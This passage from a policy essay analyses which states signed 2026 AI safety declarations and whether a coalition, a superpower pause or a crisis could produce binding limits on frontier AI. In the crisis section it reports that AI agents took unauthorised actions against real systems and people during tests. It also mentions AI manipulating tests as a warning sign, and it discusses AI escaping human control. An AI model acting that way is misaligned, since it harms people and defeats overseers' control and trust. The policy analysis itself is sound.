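| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Iceland | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Ireland | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
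| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Kenya | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Latvia | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Moldova | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Netherlands | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| South Africa | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Spain | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
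| Türkiye | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| China | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| India | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| United States | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |

Only 10 of the 20 states in the September Call had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the Call's two organisers, Norway and Finland, had not. The group is therefore not simply what remained of the Bletchley group after the great powers lost interest. Sixteen of the 20 had signed the Paris statement of 2025, but that overlap isn't very informative, because 58 countries backed the statement and it contained almost no demands.

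Canada is the only state in every column. Bahrain is not on the Bletchley list or the two after it, but it signed both texts within seven weeks in 2026. Its officials may have come to worry about AI, or they may have seen a chance to take part alongside larger countries. Bahrain is a close partner of the United States, so signing two texts that the United States stayed out of carried some risk.

Among the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, Canada and Germany signed in September, and Canada, France, Japan and Britain are on the Paris list. Italy and the United States have signed neither text. Support now looks broader than it did the day after the Call's launch, when Stanciuc described several of the biggest AI powers as missing. But the 24 states haven't all supported the same thing, because the signatories of one text want to explore a new institution, and those of the other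 want shared tests and working off-switches. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have signed both.

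## What does the record predict for a coalition on AI safety?

Five states have signed both AI texts of autumn 2026. In earlier campaigns, governments that kept signing as the texts became more specific often went on to lead the negotiations. But people mostly remember the campaigns that produced a treaty. In 2019 France and Germany launched an Alliance for Multilateralism to defend international cooperation, and sixty states signed on. Seven years later it has had little visible effect, according to International Policy Digest, an online magazine.

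Even if every successful call for a treaty had a loyal core of early signatories, having one might barely raise a call's chance of success, because many failed calls may have had one too. Suppose governments had launched 40 calls, four had succeeded, and all four successes and 30 of the 36 failures had such a core. Calls with a core would then have succeeded 4 times in 34, or 12%, compared with 10% for all calls. It is therefore safer to predict what the AI signatories will do next than whether they will get a treaty.

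### Predictions to the end of 2027

The probabilities below are rough judgements. The first two predictions can fail only if a text of the kind described appears.

| Prediction | What would refute it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| If ten or more states jointly propose binding rules on frontier AI, at least three of the five states that signed both texts will be among them | Two or fewer of the five are among them | 75% |
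| If a text commits its signatories to negotiate binding rules, at least 5 of the 20 states behind the September Call will still be missing after six months | 16 or more of the 20 have signed | 80% |
| Britain will not sign the September Call | Britain signs it | 85% |
| No negotiations on binding limits will open without both the United States and China | Talks open that neither country attends | 90% |
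| Neither the United States nor China will say publicly which inspections it would accept at its own AI developers | Either government does so | 85% |

The first prediction rests on cluster munitions and the climate talks, where states that had signed something early or in their own name were more likely to take part later. It could come true even if the AI declarations helped nobody find a partner. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, about the plan and got a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on a French island off Newfoundland. These three leaders would probably have worked together without publishing anything. If a government outside their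 circle, such as Kenya or Sierra Leone, hosted the next meeting, as Peru did for cluster munitions, that would be better evidence that the declarations help states find partners.

Support is likely to shrink once a text imposes obligations, because few governments have imposed similar ones at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which it classifies as hosting a frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Kenya, which signed the September Call, was still drafting its rules.

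Earlier campaigns give a rough idea of how many supporters a coalition might lose. Seven of the 46 states that endorsed the Oslo Declaration did not sign the cluster munition treaty in December 2008, and 4 of the 16 states behind the first nuclear statement did not vote for the negotiating mandate. The September Call is less demanding, so it has probably attracted more states that would go no further. The total number of supporters could still rise, since organisers can invite new states.

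Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. That plan gives Britain a reason to stay off the September list. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls middle powers that operate between the United States and China "technological swing states" and connects their role as brokers to strategic ambiguity. But Singapore, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates all cultivate ties with rival powers, and all four signed in September, so such states evidently do not generally avoid early lists. The prediction that Britain will stay off the list is likely to come true, but this would prove little, because Britain might also fail to sign if it had lost interest. A British signature soon after its G20 presidency ended would be better evidence that it had been holding back to mediate.

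The case for waiting, which kept supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty in a consensus forum, is even stronger for AI. Suppose a treaty with the United States and China is worth 10 to a supporter, and one without them is worth 1 now or 0.5 in two years. If p is the chance that both join by then, waiting is worth 10p + 0.5(1 − p), which is better than acting now if p is above about 5%. If more capable models would cut the value of the full treaty to 5 in the meantime, p has to be above about 11%. Supporters could therefore sensibly take their proposals to the G20 despite American opposition there. Their advantage over the weapons campaigners is that they began with open declarations, so they have no forum to leave.

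Morrow and Cope found that states hide their minimum terms, so the fifth prediction is that the terms the United States and China would accept will probably come out only through a leak or in a finished agreement. A government that named an acceptable inspection in public would invite the other to demand more. President Trump did not say in his September speech what he would accept if China offered the same restraint. Stanciuc reports that Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions in November without signing. China's new AI organisation likewise gives little indication of which inspections Beijing would allow.

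### How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

Unlike many members of the landmine ban, the 24 states that signed one of the autumn texts have little or nothing of their own to give up. Even the models of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below Schwab and colleagues' threshold for frontier models, based on estimates of the computing power used to train them. A treaty among these states would depend on outsiders about as much as the nuclear ban does.

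Three leading American developers signed the Paris Call, so the coalition may be able to influence some frontier development without the US government's consent. But these promises may not last, because a company can drop a voluntary commitment at any time and its government can pass laws that conflict with it. The earlier treaties are almost no guide to how long such promises hold.

Drafting is also slow compared with AI development. Even the landmine treaty, which was exceptionally quick, took 14 months from the Ottawa conference to the first signatures. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a treaty capping the computing power used in training might end. He assumes that NATO's members and China join, and that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so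 he recommends letting states withdraw at four months' notice. With six months' notice, as in the landmine treaty, an outsider could build a data centre and overtake a member still waiting to leave.

Finke also surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets out the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and its limits could end. An AI treaty needs such conditions more than a landmine treaty does, because most governments want to benefit from better models eventually. He recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation works out when development can safely resume.

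Finally, a powerful AI system that escaped human control would harm members and non-members alike. This gives outsiders a reason to leave restraint to others, which in Chang's model makes declarations of support worthless. But a state that builds a dangerous AI system is also exposed to it, which is hardly true of a state that lays mines abroad. A superpower might therefore have a selfish reason to stop building such systems.

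### When would a superpower want to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out when it would. In their model, two states each choose either to race to build superintelligence or to pause to make development as safe as possible. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms people at practically everything of economic value. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner loses control, both states lose C.

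Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner gets everything, and use the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper illustrates. If both pause, each still has a 50% chance of winning eventually, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, and can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 only if C is above about 1.6, so each state will keep to a mutual pause only if it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning, and it would rather pause alone only if C is above about 8.9.

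| Cost of losing control (C) | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

In the middle range, the superpowers are like the two keen states that each wait for the other to prepare a treaty. If each could convince the other that it wants to pause, both could pause without either changing its mind about AI. Below 1.6, such assurances are useless, and somebody would have to persuade at least one government that AI is more dangerous, or that winning is less valuable, than it thinks. Whether signaling or persuasion matters more between the United States and China therefore depends on how they value these outcomes, which we can't tell from their speeches.

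The result changes when one state is ahead. If its lead gives it a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will keep to a mutual pause once C is above 0.4, but its rival will do so only above 2.8. So if both governments fear losing control equally, the United States should be easier to convince. Its behaviour so far doesn't fit that prediction. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he hears Trump saying that only beating China matters, which in the model would mean a low C or a very large prize for winning.

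Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier. At the higher level of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, equally matched states can sustain a mutual pause once C is above 0.8, and will pause unconditionally once it is above 2.2. If rapid progress is making governments more confident that someone will build superintelligence, a pause is becoming harder for them to justify.

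The model has large gaps, most of which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Each of its two states decides only once, as a single actor, and both consider losing control equally bad. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause less likely to be rational. They also argue that governments' fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, new testing institutes and a 2023 American executive order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. One of the paper's seven authors is Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper shows that a moratorium could serve a superpower's interests, but it offers much weaker evidence that a moratorium is close.

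### Starting with the United States and China

The most direct strategy is to begin with the United States and China, the two countries that have the models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before another country caught up.

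The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods would weaken the limit on calculations over time. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge.

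This would be a very deep treaty in Downs and colleagues' sense. Scher and colleagues expect that the two powers could use access to AI infrastructure, security benefits and, if necessary, sanctions to bring in nearly all other states. That is plausible, since the two can offer and threaten far more than Norway or Finland could. Getting those two to agree is harder, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist.

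MIRI's *The Coalition* gives examples of enemies that joined forces against a common threat. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against Islamic State in Iraq. But Japan had already occupied part of China and Islamic State already held Iraqi cities, whereas no superintelligence exists yet and governments disagree about how dangerous one would be.

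In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes the less sweeping proposal that the two governments agree on warning signs and on which kinds of development would slow or stop if those signs appeared. The signs could include AI doing more AI research by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual growth in computing power. Cheating would only have to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, to deter both sides. The September Call also mentions thresholds, but the only response it proposes when models cross them is for states to meet.

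Both plans depend on inspections. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares some proposals for international control of AI to the American plans for atomic energy after the Second World War, which also required monitoring. The Soviet Union rejected the last of those plans, and both countries then built thousands of bombs. The paper recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety as an important first step. Middle powers could help because they run many of these forums.

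### Starting with middle powers

The alternative is to build a coalition of other countries too important for the superpowers to ignore. Its members could refuse to sell chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders, or restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. As with Barrett's trade restrictions, these measures work only once the group is large enough to hurt those who stay out, so a treaty could delay them until then.

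Suppose a coalition agreement on AI safety took effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its people. The 24 states that signed one of the autumn texts have roughly a quarter of the output but less than a tenth of the people. Adding India would put them over both thresholds. But signing a declaration that requires nothing of a government is a poor guide to whether it would join a trade conflict.

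Some members would have leverage over the supply of advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan both signed the Paris Call. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies important materials and equipment. MIRI argues that a ban on superintelligence could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. But the United States, Taiwan and South Korea hold much of that control, and none of them signed either text. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so the US government has influence over where they go.

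Access to European customers may be a better source of influence, but experts disagree about how much it would achieve, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. Some argue that a company could sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the documentation that EU law requires, so the rules would change little elsewhere. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. On either view, a rule that changes how companies train a model should have more influence abroad than one that requires a report.

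Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considers the whole strategy misguided. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he calls the idea that middle powers can substantially influence American and Chinese frontier development "untenable in the world as it is today". He thinks pursuing it makes safety advocates less credible to governments that now care more about their own national interests. He would rather have advocates make the use of AI go well in their own countries. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) likewise write that the race middle powers can compete in is adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

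The weapons bans partly support Leicht's argument. Thirteen of the 24 signatories belong to NATO, so the United States can pressure each of them separately over trade or defence. Most NATO members joined the landmine ban without the United States, but none joined the nuclear ban, which covered weapons that the United States considered essential to its defence and theirs. If it comes to see its lead in AI as equally essential, the nuclear ban is the better guide to how its allies would act. Leicht's argument is less persuasive against modest aims, such as getting companies to make promises like those in the Paris Call.

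Leicht also wants middle powers to build their own frontier models. In a summary of a podcast interview, Tom Reed estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That would require a much more committed coalition than either autumn text has produced. It would also add another competitor to the race, which Roussel and colleagues expect to make a pause less likely.

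### Waiting for a crisis

Some analysts doubt that either strategy can work in ordinary times. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. In this view, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, rapid progress also requires existing institutions that governments can build on. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model as an opening for middle powers to coordinate. They could start with the loose network they already have for sharing information about AI risks, though it isn't designed for political action.

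The history of cluster munitions fits this view well. The war in Lebanon changed governments' minds in 2006, and Norway was ready with a plan. But the landmine ban followed years of steady campaigning rather than a single shock. The largest military powers joined neither treaty, so neither refutes the narrower claim that only a crisis would move the United States and China.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. The September Call followed, but the United States did not change its position. The incidents may have been too minor to count as a crisis, or they may have influenced only governments that were already worried.

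The claim is hard to test, because after any agreement people can call some earlier event the crisis. Defining a crisis beforehand helps, for example as an AI failure that kills people or shuts down essential services in several countries. The claim would be wrong if the United States and China accepted binding limits without such an event.

A crisis might also make an agreement less likely. A government that sees a rival's AI cripple a power grid could conclude that AI is too dangerous to race for, or that it must have the best AI itself. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equally matched states that would lose 0.7 by coming second can sustain a mutual pause once C is above 0.8. If the attack convinced them that the winner would take everything, raising that loss to 1, C would have to be twice as high.
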